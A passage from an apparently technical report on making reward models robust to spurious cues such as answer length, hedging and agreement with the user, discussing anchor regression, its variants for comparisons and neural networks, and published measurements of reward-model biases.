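| Annotator | Yes, unless the response decides who judges it | Rating level, expertise, self-written prompts | Both |
| Vendor | As for annotators | The same, for a whole group | PRISM used a single platform |
| Collection wave | Usually | Who judges, and what they ask | Two waves in Community Alignment |
| Interface version | Usually | Rating level, care in reading | PRISM used a single interface |
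| Prompt source | Not if annotators choose it | Topic, difficulty, length | Conversation type in PRISM |
| Generating model | Only if earlier ratings don't select it | Length, style, quality | 21 models in PRISM |
| Order of presentation | Yes, if random | Ratings only | Not in Community Alignment's metadata |
| Random length instruction | Yes | Length and content | No |

### Annotators, vendors and waves

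An annotator's identity is a plausible anchor because it exists before the response does. It stops being exogenous if a vendor sends long or difficult responses to its senior staff, because length and difficulty then influence who the annotator is. In PRISM, education and familiarity with language models are also plausible anchors, because participants reported them before seeing any responses. After each conversation, participants also rated the chosen model on attributes such as fluency. Those ratings depend on the response, so they can't serve as anchors.

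Annotators differ in how generous they are, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that slider scores are less comparable between people than rankings are. PRISM annotators also write their own prompts, so who the annotator is can affect the topic, the length and the rating. The slope of rating on length is not guaranteed to be smaller between annotators than within them. If annotators differ mainly in expertise, as in the earlier example of medical experts, the penalty will increase reliance on length.

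Sample size is also a limit. PRISM contains 68,371 rated responses, or about 46 per participant, so by Londschien's approximation the effective γ with one anchor per person could not go much above 46. Grouping people gives larger batches. Outside the UK and the US, Kirk and colleagues recruited through 33 country-specific studies, and a developer could treat each study as a batch. The guarantee would then cover shifts like those between countries, but the next group of annotators might differ in other ways.

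Vendors and collection waves are closest to the changes a developer expects, but there are usually very few of them. Community Alignment's second wave deliberately recruited more people with less education, and Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models had memorised traits of this group. Two waves give only one contrast, so the robustness set is again a line segment. A third wave that recruited older people would probably fall outside it.

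Changes to an interface are similar. A new slider or page layout affects how people rate and perhaps how much they read, but has no obvious effect on answer length unless the developer changes the models at the same time. PRISM used one interface and collected all its data within a month, so it has no such variation.

### Prompts and generating models

Prompts are exogenous only if the annotators don't choose them. PRISM lets us compare a chosen and a partly assigned variable in the same data. Participants picked their own topics, and Kirk and colleagues found that some aspects of identity predicted those choices. A prompt's topic therefore depends partly on who the annotator is, so it can't serve as an anchor when expertise is the hidden confounder.

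Conversation type is a better candidate. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for two conversations about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Participants chose the order, and some missed the quota, but the published dataset includes a balanced subset in which everyone contributes equally to each type. In that subset, type is unrelated to any fixed trait of the annotator. It can still affect ratings directly, since people may judge answers about religion or abortion by different standards from answers about cooking. The reward model also sees the prompt, so it may be able to infer the type, in which case the penalty would have little effect.

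The generating model clearly affects length and style, but in PRISM it is at best exogenous only on the first turn of a conversation. Up to four models answered the opening prompt. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study of personalised fine-tuning, describes how the highest-rated model then wrote all the remaining responses. From the second turn on, the model therefore depends on the participant's own earlier rating. Even the first turn has a small problem, because the system dropped any response that took more than 30 seconds, and slow responses may well differ from fast ones.

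Even if the data is restricted to first turns, models still differ in quality, which is the larger problem. If the better models write longer answers, the between-model slope is steep and a larger γ increases reliance on length, just as in the vendor example. There is also evidence that reward models can recognise a generating model by its style. To the extent that they do so through features the final layer can read linearly, OLS residuals are already uncorrelated with the generating model's identity and the penalty is close to zero. The penalty can have more effect when the anchor is hard to infer from the text, as the vendor is.

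### Random order and random instructions

Randomising an anchor guarantees that it is exogenous, but not that it affects the spurious cue. If a developer shows responses in random order and people favour the first one, order affects the judgment but not response length. The part of the residual that order predicts is then the same for every length coefficient, so changing γ doesn't change the model's reliance on length.

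A random instruction to write briefly or at length changes the cue directly and seems the most promising candidate. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a similar instrument for reward modelling, in which randomly assigned response templates fix the format independently of the content, though he reports no experiment. He says the instrument affects preferences only through true quality, but his example doesn't fit that description, because a template that leaves the content alone changes the surface features instead. Randomly assigning such templates would measure how much people care about format, which is needed to set a length or formatting coefficient but isn't the effect of quality that Fokoué wants to estimate.

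A model told to write at length will also add information, which the judge in Hu and colleagues' experiments favoured. If the reward model has no separate measure of completeness, the length coefficient for large γ will include both the value of the extra information and any effect of length itself. That coefficient is appropriate for a policy that lengthens its answers as the instructed model did, but it over-rewards a policy that pads. A developer could make length and information vary separately by adding a second randomly assigned instruction, such as one to restate points without adding new ones.

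PRISM comes close to having such an anchor. It instructed every model to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, partly so that length would not confound preferences. Because the limit was the same for all responses, it cannot serve as an anchor, and it also reduces the variation in length available to other anchors. Randomly assigning limits of 50 or 150 words would have required only a small change to the system prompt and made the dataset much more useful for anchor regression.

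### When the judges follow different rules

The anchors discussed so far add some amount to length, expertise or ratings. Theorem 1 doesn't cover annotator pools that value length differently, because that difference changes the matrix B.

A small invented example shows that the penalty cannot even detect the difference. Two pools of equal size judge answers with the same distribution of lengths, with mean 0 and variance 1. The first pool ignores length, and the second adds one point per unit:

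first pool: Y = noise

second pool: Y = L + noise

OLS gives a length coefficient of 0.5, which overrates long answers for the first pool and underrates them for the second. The errors are reversed for short answers, so the average residual is zero in both pools. It would be zero with any other coefficient too, so the penalty is always zero and every γ returns 0.5. If the noise has variance 1, the average squared error is 1.25 in training. With a new pool that subtracts one point per unit of length, it rises to 3.25 regardless of γ.

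Rothenhäusler and colleagues leave changes of this kind, which they call interventions on edge functions, to future work. Other penalties are sensitive to these changes, including invariant risk minimisation, which Fokoué recommends for distribution shift. It penalises a model if rescaling its predictions would reduce the error in any one environment. In the example, that penalty is zero only when the length coefficient is zero, because no other value suits both pools. The model then fits the training data less well, and Oberst and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that the method needs many environments to find a truly invariant model, even in linear settings.

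How much people's rules differ probably depends on the feature. Kirk and colleagues asked PRISM's participants to rate the importance of various attributes in a language model from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Alignment with the participant's own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. These stated weights correlated only weakly with the reasons participants later gave for choosing a response, and the figures above don't cover length. Still, the ratings suggest that purely additive shifts describe disagreements about factual questions better than they describe disagreements about values.

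Community Alignment allows a more direct check. At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can compare choices by people who read the same responses. If some consistently choose the longer answer and others the shorter one, the difference can't come from the responses. It suggests that they judge by different rules, in which case increasing γ is the wrong remedy.

### Anchors measured with noise

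The variable that shifts the data distribution may not be recorded. For example, a dataset may contain only a rough proxy for annotators' expertise, such as self-reported familiarity with the subject. Oberst and colleagues analyze what happens when such a proxy replaces the anchor, assuming the proxy is a linear function of the true anchor plus independent noise.

With a single anchor, the result depends on the proxy's reliability ρ, the share of its variance that comes from the true anchor. Using the proxy with a weight of γ gives the same solution as using the true anchor with a smaller weight:

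effective γ = 1 + (γ − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.4, a nominal γ of 5 is effectively 2.6. In the first length example, the coefficient would be 0.43, between the 0.67 that OLS gives and the 0.29 that γ = 5 should give. The developer would think the guarantee covered shifts of up to 2.2 times the usual size, but it would only cover shifts of up to 1.6 times.

Raising γ would compensate if the developer knew the reliability ρ, but the features, ratings and proxy alone generally don't determine it. Oberst and colleagues give a set of variances and covariances that fits every reliability from 0.06 to 1. A developer who overestimates ρ gets less protection than intended, and one who underestimates it loses accuracy to protect against larger shifts than planned. The problem disappears only in the limit of large γ, where a proxy that reflects every direction of the anchor gives the same solution as the anchor.

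With several anchors, measurement noise also distorts the shape of the robustness set, and no single γ can restore it. Oberst and colleagues simulated a system in which one anchor affected the causes of the label and another, measured with much more noise, affected its consequences. The consequences then looked more stable than they were, and the regression gave them more weight. A reward model could go wrong in the same way if a developer had exact records of what changed the length of answers but poor records of what changed their formatting. The penalty would limit the model's reliance on length but do much less to limit its reliance on formatting.

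A second proxy solves the problem if its noise is independent of the first one's. For a single anchor with proxies W and Z, Oberst and colleagues replace the penalty term with

average of (residual × W) × average of (residual × Z) / average of (W × Z)

Independent noise drops out of all three averages, so the term is the same as it would be with the true anchor, and the original guarantee applies in full. With several anchors, each proxy must reflect all of them. Two proxies that each measure a different anchor don't help, because neither can be used to estimate the other's noise.

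PRISM participants report both how familiar they are with language models and how often they use them. These answers could serve as two proxies for experience, but someone who overstates one may well overstate the other. Such shared errors inflate the average of W × Z, which makes the penalty too small and gives the model less protection than the formula is meant to provide. A short test of subject knowledge, scored separately from the self-reports, would be a safer second proxy.

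## Writing the anchor penalty for ratings, comparisons and neural networks

Theorem 1 requires a numerical label, squared error and a linear model. A developer can nearly meet these conditions by training on ratings and leaving the underlying language model unchanged. Training on comparisons or fine-tuning the network violates these conditions, and comparisons also make the most obvious anchors useless.

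### Ratings and a linear layer

The closest match to the theory is a linear layer trained on frozen features, meaning that the language model's own weights never change. With collection batches as the anchor, the procedure has six steps:

1. Run each prompt and response through the language model once and store the numbers its last layer produces. These are the features.
2. Record which batch each response came from, and keep this label out of the features.
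3. Subtract the overall average from every feature and from the ratings.
4. Multiply each batch's averages by √γ, as described earlier, and leave the deviations from them alone.
5. Regress the new ratings on the new features by least squares.
6. To score a new response, subtract the averages found in step 3 from its features, apply the coefficients, and add back the average rating.

Suppose γ = 4 and a rating is 0.5 above its batch's average, which is 0.3 above the overall average. The rating is then 0.8 above the overall average, and step 4 changes this to 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.1. Step 6 doesn't use the batch label, so the model can also score a policy's responses, which don't belong to any batch.

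With thousands of features, step 5 will usually also need an ordinary penalty on the size of the coefficients. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, notes that the lasso, which sets many coefficients to zero, can replace least squares on the transformed data. Theorem 1 still gives the resulting model's worst-case error, because it holds for any coefficients, but another model may now have a lower worst-case error. The two penalties also interact. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, found in hospital data that the best γ fell about tenfold when the ordinary penalty rose tenfold. Tuning both together on left-out batches is therefore safer than setting γ from the expected size of the shift alone.

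Tuning γ can't make up for having too few batches. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) used an environment label as the anchor in a simulation with two features. Anchor regression never reached the causal coefficients, however large γ became, because the label supplied only one restriction for two unknowns. Using 20 batches as the anchor would supply at most 19 restrictions.

### Residuals for choices

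A comparison yields a choice, so there is no numerical rating to subtract a prediction from. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (Kook, Sick and Bühlmann, 2021) extends the method to such labels by using score residuals. A score residual is the rate at which the log-likelihood of the observed outcome changes when a small constant is added to the model's score. For normally distributed ratings, it equals the ordinary residual divided by the standard deviation of the noise.

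In the Bradley–Terry model, the score is the difference in reward, d = r(x, a) − r(x, b). Let y be 1 if the judge chose a and 0 if the judge chose b. The score residual is then

e = y − 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

or the observed choice minus the predicted probability. If the model gives the longer answer a 73% chance, the residual is 0.27 when the judge chooses it and −0.73 when the judge doesn't. The penalised loss is

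average of −log(probability of the observed choice) + ξ × average of (part of e predicted by A)²

where ξ sets the strength of the penalty. ξ = 0 gives ordinary training. For normally distributed ratings with constant variance, the formula reduces to anchor regression with ξ = (γ − 1)/2.

For choices, there is no proof that this loss equals a worst-case error. Kook and colleagues prove a weaker result for the limit of a large penalty. If the average score residual is a linear function of the anchors, then setting the anchors to any value leaves that average unchanged. The linearity condition holds automatically when the anchors are batches, but only for the batches in the data, so the result gives little assurance about a new vendor. It also covers only the average residual, whereas in the linear model the whole distribution of residuals stays the same.

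The link between the penalty and causal effects is weaker too. In one simulation by Kook and colleagues, the label had 4, 6 or 10 ordered categories and the anchor was an instrument. With a numerical label, linear anchor regression would have recovered the causal coefficient in the limit. With score residuals the estimate stayed biased, which they attribute to the non-linear relation between features and label. Predictions improved when the test shift was large compared with the training shifts, and got worse otherwise. They also warn that extremely large shifts can push nearly all labels into one category, a problem that is most severe when there are only two categories, as in pairwise comparisons.

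Another experiment used the method to predict house prices in each of 92 Boston towns from data on the other 91. A mild penalty improved predictions for the three towns hardest to predict and worsened them for most of the rest. This trade-off is expected from anchor regression, although no theorem guarantees it here.

### Probit or logistic

Londschien and colleagues also use score residuals for yes-or-no outcomes, but they replace the logistic curve with the probit model's curve, Φ, which is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. They do this because the anchor objective is then convex, so it has no separate local minima in which training could get stuck. The logistic version is not convex. For comparisons, the same change would turn the Bradley–Terry model into Thurstone's older model, in which the probability of preferring a is Φ(d).

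The difference comes from how the residuals behave when the model is confidently wrong. A logistic residual can't exceed 1, so the penalty levels off and does little to correct the error, while a probit residual keeps growing roughly in proportion to the error. For a single comparison, the second derivative of the logistic loss shows that convexity fails once γ exceeds 2. This agrees with a plot by Londschien and colleagues, in which the logistic loss is visibly non-convex at γ = 4.

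However, that plot covers a single observation, and the probit loss can also lose convexity when a batch contains both kinds of choice. Suppose a batch has two comparisons. In the first, the judge chose a and the model gives even odds. In the second, the judge chose b, but the model scores a higher by 5. At γ = 5, the likelihood contributes 0.64 to the second derivative of the probit loss with respect to the first score, and the penalty contributes −1.10. The total is −0.47 after rounding, and because it is negative, the loss is not convex.

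The choice of curve therefore seems less important for reward models than it was for Londschien and colleagues, whose training algorithm relied on second derivatives. Kook and colleagues fitted their logistic models by stochastic gradient descent, starting from the unpenalized solution. A developer could do the same and keep the Bradley–Terry model.

### Why batch anchors fail for comparisons

Using the batch or annotator as the anchor, as one would for ratings, has no effect on a reward model trained on comparisons. The derivation below is new and unpublished.

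Suppose that a coin flip decides which of the two responses the dataset lists as a. Swapping them changes y to 1 − y and d to −d. The new residual is

(1 − y) − 1 / (1 + exp(d)) = −(y − 1 / (1 + exp(−d))) = −e

so each residual is as likely to appear with one sign as with the other. The expected residual is therefore zero within every batch and for every annotator, whatever the reward model. A model that rewards nothing but length has the same penalty as a perfect one, and raising ξ changes nothing. The same holds for the probit, or for any other curve that treats the two responses symmetrically.

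In a finite sample, the batch averages won't be exactly zero. With n comparisons in a batch, the squared average is about the mean squared residual divided by n. Raising ξ would then put slightly more weight on ordinary prediction error without adding any protection against shifts.

If the dataset lists responses in the order judges saw them, and judges favour the first, the batch average stays above zero even in a very large sample. It equals the first response's actual win rate minus one half, because random order makes every reward model's average predicted probability one half. The penalty is then a constant, so it still can't change any coefficient.

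Many preference datasets store the chosen and rejected responses in separate columns. If the developer treats the chosen response as response a, then y is always 1, and every residual equals the model's probability for the rejected response. The average residual in a batch is then no longer zero, but it mostly measures how hard the batch is to predict.

Suppose careful annotators choose the better response 90% of the time, careless ones choose it 60% of the time, and the reward model predicts both rates correctly. The average residual is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the careful batch and 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 for the careless one. The penalty is well above zero even though the model's probabilities are correct. If the model instead predicted 70% for the careless batch, that batch's average residual would fall to 0.46 and the penalty would shrink. The penalty would therefore reward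 overconfidence about the least reliable annotators, and a developer who saw it fall during training might think the method was working.

### Anchors that change sign with the responses

The remedy is an anchor that also changes sign when the responses swap places. The product of anchor and residual then stays the same under the swap, so it no longer averages to zero.

To use the generating model as an anchor, create one variable for each model g. It is +1 if g wrote response a, −1 if g wrote response b, and 0 if g wrote both or neither. The residual is uncorrelated with this variable exactly when

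number of comparisons g won = sum of g's predicted win probabilities

counting only comparisons with other models. A large penalty therefore pushes the reward model to reproduce each generator's average win rate. In sports, where the Bradley–Terry model gives each team its own strength, *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* notes that the likelihood equations already require this equality for every team. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) calls it the retrodictive criterion. A reward model doesn't have a separate strength for each generator, so it has to match the win rates using features of the text alone.

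In an invented example, length is the model's only feature and one generator's answers are 200 words longer than another's. When both answers come from the same generator, judges choose one that is 200 words longer 73% of the time, which gives the familiar coefficient of 0.5 per 100 words. If the wordier generator wins half of its comparisons with the other, a large penalty drives the coefficient to 0. If it wins 88% of them because it is also more accurate, the penalty drives the coefficient to 1.0. As with ratings, the penalty lowers the coefficient when the slope between generators is smaller than the slope within them and raises it when the slope between them is larger.

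| Anchor for a comparison | Changes sign with the swap? | What a large penalty enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Batch, vendor or annotator | No | Nothing |
| Difference in generating model | Yes | Each generator's predicted win rate matches its actual one |
| Difference in length instruction | Yes | The predicted win rate of answers written "at length" matches the actual one |
| Difference in position | Yes | Nothing if the order is random, because the penalty is constant |
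| Batch × difference in length | Yes | The length coefficient fits every batch equally well |

For a randomly assigned length instruction, the anchor is +1 if only response a was told to write at length, −1 if only response b was, and 0 if the instructions were the same. This avoids the problem with generators, because the same model writes both kinds of answer. Multiplying the anchor by batch indicators would require the correct win rate in each batch separately.

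As with ratings, these anchors help only if the features don't already identify them. If a weighted sum of the features equals the generator variable, maximum likelihood makes the predicted and actual win rates equal without the anchor penalty.

A developer can also keep Theorem 1 for paired data by predicting how much better one response is instead of which one wins. The annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference recorded this strength of preference, and a developer with a rating for each response can subtract one from the other. If the linear equations hold for each response, subtracting one set from the other gives equations of the same form for the differences, with the difference in anchors as the anchor. The developer can then regress the difference in ratings on the difference in features with the usual squared-error penalty, and the theorem applies unchanged. Anything about the judge that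 adds equally to both responses cancels out, including generosity and, in this linear model, the part of expertise that affects both alike.

### Multiplying the batch by the length difference

We can also create one anchor per batch, equal to the length difference for comparisons in that batch and zero elsewhere. These anchors change sign when the two responses are swapped. A large penalty then pushes the correlation between the residual and the length difference toward zero in every batch, so no single batch would fit better with a different length coefficient. This looks like a way to handle judges who follow different rules.

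The condition resembles the one in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). However, that method penalises the squared gradient of the loss with respect to a rescaling of the predictions rather than the length coefficient, a difference that matters when judges disagree.

In the earlier example, one pool of judges ignores length and the other adds one point per unit of length. Here, Y and L are differences between two responses. If the length coefficient is b, the residual contains −bL in the first pool and (1 − b)L in the second. The penalty is proportional to the average of b² and (1 − b)², which is smallest at b = 0.5. OLS also gives b = 0.5, so increasing γ has no effect on b. The penalty in invariant risk minimisation can reach zero, at b = 0, only because its gradient includes an additional factor of b.

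The new penalty is above zero at every b, so it reflects the disagreement, but it can't reduce the model's reliance on length when length is the only feature. With more features, training could shift weight towards any that explain why the pools differ, such as how technical the prompt is.

Theorem 1 doesn't cover this anchor. Length isn't exogenous, so its product with a batch label isn't either, and a new pool of judges with a different rule would still change the matrix B. The case for the penalty would therefore have to rest on how well it performs on left-out batches.

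### Training a whole network

Fine-tuning the language model makes the reward a nonlinear function f of the text. Bühlmann keeps the same objective and simply puts f(X) in place of the weighted sum, with the aim of allowing any machine-learning method, including deep neural networks. For ratings, the loss can be written as

average of (rating − f)² + (γ − 1) × average of (batch-mean residual)²

The second term is awkward to compute because networks train on minibatches, which are small random samples of the data. A batch-mean residual depends on every response from that round of collection, and a minibatch might contain only eight of them.

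The bias that Londschien describes for small batches therefore applies to each minibatch, where noise inflates the squared average residual. With m responses from each batch in a minibatch, the excess has the same effect as lowering γ:

effective γ = γ / (1 + (γ − 1)/m)

For m = 8, a nominal γ of 5 has an effective value of 3.3, and no setting of γ can raise the effective value above 8. This limit depends on the minibatch, not the dataset, so collecting 10,000 ratings per batch wouldn't raise it.

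*Invariant Risk Minimization* solves the same problem for squared gradients by drawing two separate samples from an environment and multiplying their average gradients. The equivalent for anchor regression is to multiply the mean residuals of two separate groups from the same batch. Their errors are independent, so the product is correct on average. Londschien instead suggests subtracting the estimated excess from the squared average, which is algebraically the same as averaging the products of all pairs of different residuals.

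Both corrections have drawbacks. The estimate can be negative, and Londschien points out that the corrected objective is no longer convex. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) reports that no unbiased estimate of the invariance penalty is guaranteed to be non-negative, although two rough fixes worked well in its experiments. Noise may be a bigger problem. If the residuals have variance 1 and each group has four responses, the product has a standard deviation of about 0.25 even when the true value is zero, and γ = 41 multiplies this by 40. A developer could reduce the noise by keeping a running average of each batch's residual over many training steps. The problem doesn't arise with frozen features, because the regression uses all the data at once.

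A large γ also makes gradient-based training less stable, because it increases the curvature of the loss in the directions that the penalty controls. Londschien and colleagues found that training an early version of their tree-based method diverged whenever γ reached 50, even with very small steps. Second-order updates fixed this, but they are much harder to compute for a large neural network.

Large networks can also memorise their training data. If the model fits every rating exactly, all the residuals are zero, so the penalty is zero too, whatever cues the model relies on. The developer would have to stop training early or compute the batch averages on responses the model hasn't trained on.

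Even if the penalty is computed perfectly, Theorem 1 doesn't apply to neural networks. Its proof uses the fact that a shift adds a fixed multiple of itself to the residual, so the effect of large shifts can be predicted from small ones in training. A network can behave differently outside the range of its training data. For example, it might ignore length when answers are within 3 units of the average, but add 2 points for every unit beyond that. If all the training answers are within 3 units, its penalty is the same as that of a model that always ignores length. A policy that writes answers 10 units longer than average would still gain 14 points.

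*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves a formal version of this for classification. It constructs a model that matches the ideal invariant predictor on nearly all of the training data and has an invariance penalty close to zero. On test data far enough from the training environments, the model behaves almost exactly like one trained without the penalty. The theorem is about a different penalty, but the construction works because a penalty computed on training data doesn't constrain the model elsewhere, which is also true of anchor regression.

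Londschien and colleagues acknowledge that their nonlinear method has no such guarantee, apart from a preliminary result for infinite γ. They find it somewhat reassuring that decision trees predict constant values outside the training range, but a neural network has no such built-in limit.

### A guarantee for nonlinear models

In *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025) prove a guarantee that allows for nonlinearity and covers shifts of limited size. They assume that the inputs are complicated functions of a few latent variables, and that these variables and the label follow linear equations. If a model can recover the latent variables, the linear theory applies to them.

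Their method has two steps. The first trains an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses the input into a short list of numbers and a decoder reconstructs the input from that list. An extra term in the loss encourages the compressed numbers to follow a normal distribution within each environment. The second step fits a linear model to the compressed numbers with a method called DRIG, from *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023). DRIG compares every environment with a reference environment and minimises

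error in the reference + γ × average of (error in each environment − error in the reference)

Here "error" means the average squared error, and all variables are measured from their averages in the reference environment. Anchor regression penalises only the mean residuals, while DRIG also accounts for changes in the residuals' variance. *Causality-oriented robustness* proves that DRIG therefore protects against shifts in more directions than anchor regression whenever the variances of the shifts differ between environments. The added protection would help if one vendor's responses were not longer on average than another's but varied much more in length.

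Sola and colleagues prove that the DRIG loss on the compressed numbers equals the largest average squared error over a set of shifts whose size depends on γ. This is a direct counterpart of Theorem 1, except that the shifts act on the latent variables instead of the observed inputs. They also prove that no function of the inputs, however complicated, has a lower worst-case error. This second result requires that the noise and the shifts follow elliptical distributions, a family that includes the normal distribution, and that the average shift affects the label only through the latent variables. The second condition rules out a new panel of judges that is simply more generous.

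The experiment used simulated data in which a polynomial turned two latent variables into ten observed ones. Training used one reference environment and four shifted ones, with 2,000 samples each. The method had lower errors on shifted test data than an ordinary neural network or one trained with invariant risk minimisation. Setting γ too high increased the error again, as expected when the real shifts are limited. The results held when the test data violated the assumption of elliptical noise.

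The second test used gene activity in single human cells. The model predicted one gene's activity from that of nine others, using 11,485 cells from the reference condition and 100 to 500 from each of ten experiments that disturbed one of the ten genes. The test data came from experiments on other genes. The method generally predicted better than both alternatives, especially with a higher γ, though its performance levelled off once γ exceeded about 10. These experiments show that the approach can work, but nine inputs are far fewer than a language model's features, so it may not work for text.

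To apply the guarantee to a reward model, a developer could skip the autoencoder and use the language model's frozen features as the representation. The guarantee would then require the features to be a linear function of the latent variables, plus a constant, with no latent variable lost. Sola and colleagues rely on theorems showing that certain autoencoders meet this requirement, for example when the latent variables follow a mixture of normal distributions and the decoder is piecewise linear. Language models learn by predicting text, so those theorems don't apply to their features.

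Having too many features is also a problem. Suppose the features include both length and the square of length. If every answer becomes t units longer, the first feature rises by t, but the second rises by 2t × length + t², which is larger for longer answers. The shift is no longer independent of everything else, so the guarantee doesn't cover a reward model that gives weight to the second feature. The features a network learns from text probably include many such nonlinear functions of length.

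Preference data also lacks a natural reference environment, because every batch comes from a particular group of people and models. The choice of reference matters because the theory assumes that the other batches contain the reference's variation plus something extra. If the reference varies more than the other batches in some direction, a large enough γ makes the DRIG loss fall as errors in that direction grow, and the loss may then have no minimum.

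A developer can check this before training any reward model, using only the covariance matrix of the features in each batch. Under the assumptions of Sola and colleagues, no weighted sum of the features should vary less in another batch than in the reference, apart from sampling noise. If one clearly does, either the reference is a poor choice or the shifts aren't additive in these features. Passing the check wouldn't prove that the features are linear in the latent variables.

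## What observation shows about the cues reward models use

Anchor regression is worth trying only if reward models rely on spurious cues and their training data contain variables that affect those cues. Studies of existing reward models, and of new ones trained with standard methods, give evidence on both points. They show that reward models respond to length, hedging and writing style, but whether longer responses score higher or lower depends on how the effect is measured.

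### Two measures of length, two opposite answers

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Four are recent and score between 70% and 89% on RewardBench 2. The fifth uses the older DeBERTa network and scores 26%.

To test for length bias, they had a language model write correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same language model then rewrote each correct solution with more explanation, raising the average to 477 words. If length doesn't affect a reward model's scores, the concise and verbose versions should outscore the incorrect solution equally often. The last column of the table gives a different measure, the rank correlation between reward and length across the responses in RewardBench 2.

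| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |

All five models give higher rewards to longer responses on RewardBench 2, but lengthening a correct solution lowers its win rate with the four recent models. Fein and colleagues suggest that developers of the newer models overcorrected when they curated their data to remove a preference for length.

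Part of the disagreement comes from pooling different prompts. Some prompts call for longer answers and also receive higher rewards, but a prompt's reward level doesn't affect which of its responses wins. Fein and colleagues also scored 64 responses to each of 512 open-ended prompts. The average size of the correlation between reward and length was 0.32 when they pooled the prompts and 0.10 within a prompt.

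Even a correlation within one prompt doesn't show that length affects the reward, because longer responses also differ in content. The rewriting test comes closer to measuring reliance on length, since it starts from the same solution, but the rewrites add explanation as well as words. For the four recent models, the length coefficient may be too low, at least on maths problems, so a developer shouldn't assume that it is too high.

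### Hedging, answer order and agreement with the user

Fein and colleagues made similar edits for other cues. When they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer, it beat a direct but incorrect one less often, by 22.6 percentage points on average. When both answers were wrong, the hedged one should have scored higher, but on multiple-choice maths questions the recent models scored it higher in at most 6% of cases.

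The order of the options in a multiple-choice question also affected the rewards. Accuracy varied as the correct option moved between the four positions, with a standard deviation of 0.8 to 28 points depending on the model and the questions. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the others favoured the first over the last. These options are part of the prompt, so the result is not evidence about the order in which annotators see two responses, which an earlier section considered as an anchor.

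To test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user too readily, Fein and colleagues put a suggested answer in the user's message. They kept only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward model still favoured it in 24% of cases for Skywork-Qwen-8B and up to 63% for DeBERTa. Reward models favoured correct suggestions in between 60% and nearly 100% of cases. Agreement can therefore be a misleading or a useful cue, depending on the user.

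### Removing a cue from a finished reward model

Fein and colleagues also tried to correct these biases without retraining. For length, they averaged the reward model's final-layer features over verbose solutions, subtracted the average over concise ones, and scaled the difference to length one. This gives a direction p in the space of features. They then removed the part of each response's features h that lies along p, before the last layer computes the reward:

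corrected features = h − α (p · h) p

With α = 1, the removal is complete. The verbose solution's win rate rose from 56.2% to 75.5% in AllenAI-Llama-8B and from 71.0% to 81.4% in Skywork-Qwen-8B. In DeBERTa it fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, close to the rate for concise solutions. Skywork-Llama-8B's two-point improvement was not statistically significant. The same method brought the average penalty for hedging close to zero in every model except DeBERTa, where it slightly overcorrected. It also reduced the effect of answer order in three of the five models.

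The correction failed for sycophancy. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, on a varied set of reasoning tasks, it cut agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%, but it also cut the share of the model's own errors that a correct suggestion fixed from 57.0% to 16.8%. Removing a cue can also discard useful information when the cue is partly valid. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between a reward model's preference for answers labelled with high confidence and whether those answers were correct. Fully removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B.

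Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly after the length correction, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues report that this is statistically no worse, but their test treated a loss of up to five points as no worse. When the reward models picked the best of 64 maths solutions, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, and the other four models changed by at most 0.2 points.

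The correction is closely related to anchor regression, though the following comparison is new and unpublished. Suppose a developer has ratings for verbose and concise answers and uses the type of answer as the anchor. Let δ be the difference in average features between the two types, D the difference in average rating, and w the weights of the last layer. As γ grows, anchor regression pushes the weights towards

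w · δ = D

so that the model predicts the right average rating for each type. The correction by Fein and colleagues instead sets w · δ to 0. The two conditions agree only if people rate verbose and concise answers equally on average. Anchor regression estimates the value of the extra text from ratings, while the correction assumes that it has none. Anchor regression also readjusts the other weights, which the correction leaves alone.

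They also found, less encouragingly for anchor regression, that a linear classifier could tell verbose solutions from concise ones almost perfectly using the final-layer features of the four recent models. As shown earlier, an anchor has no effect if it can be inferred from the features. If a random instruction made some answers almost three times as long as others, ordinary training would already come close to satisfying the condition above, so the penalty would have little effect. A milder instruction, under which the two groups overlap in length, would be harder to infer from the text. Even limits of 50 and 150 words may be too far apart.

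### Measuring what reward models memorise

To find out which features of the training data reward models pick up, Verhoeven and colleagues measured memorisation for each pair of responses:

memorisation = average probability of the annotator's choice if the pair was in the training data − the same average if it was not

If a reward model gives the annotator's choice an average probability of 0.9 when trained on the pair and 0.3 when not, the memorisation is 0.6. To estimate both averages, Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 copies of a one-billion-parameter reward model per dataset on different subsets of users. Each pair was in the training data for 20 copies but not the other five. They used about 58,000 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from the English part of Community Alignment.

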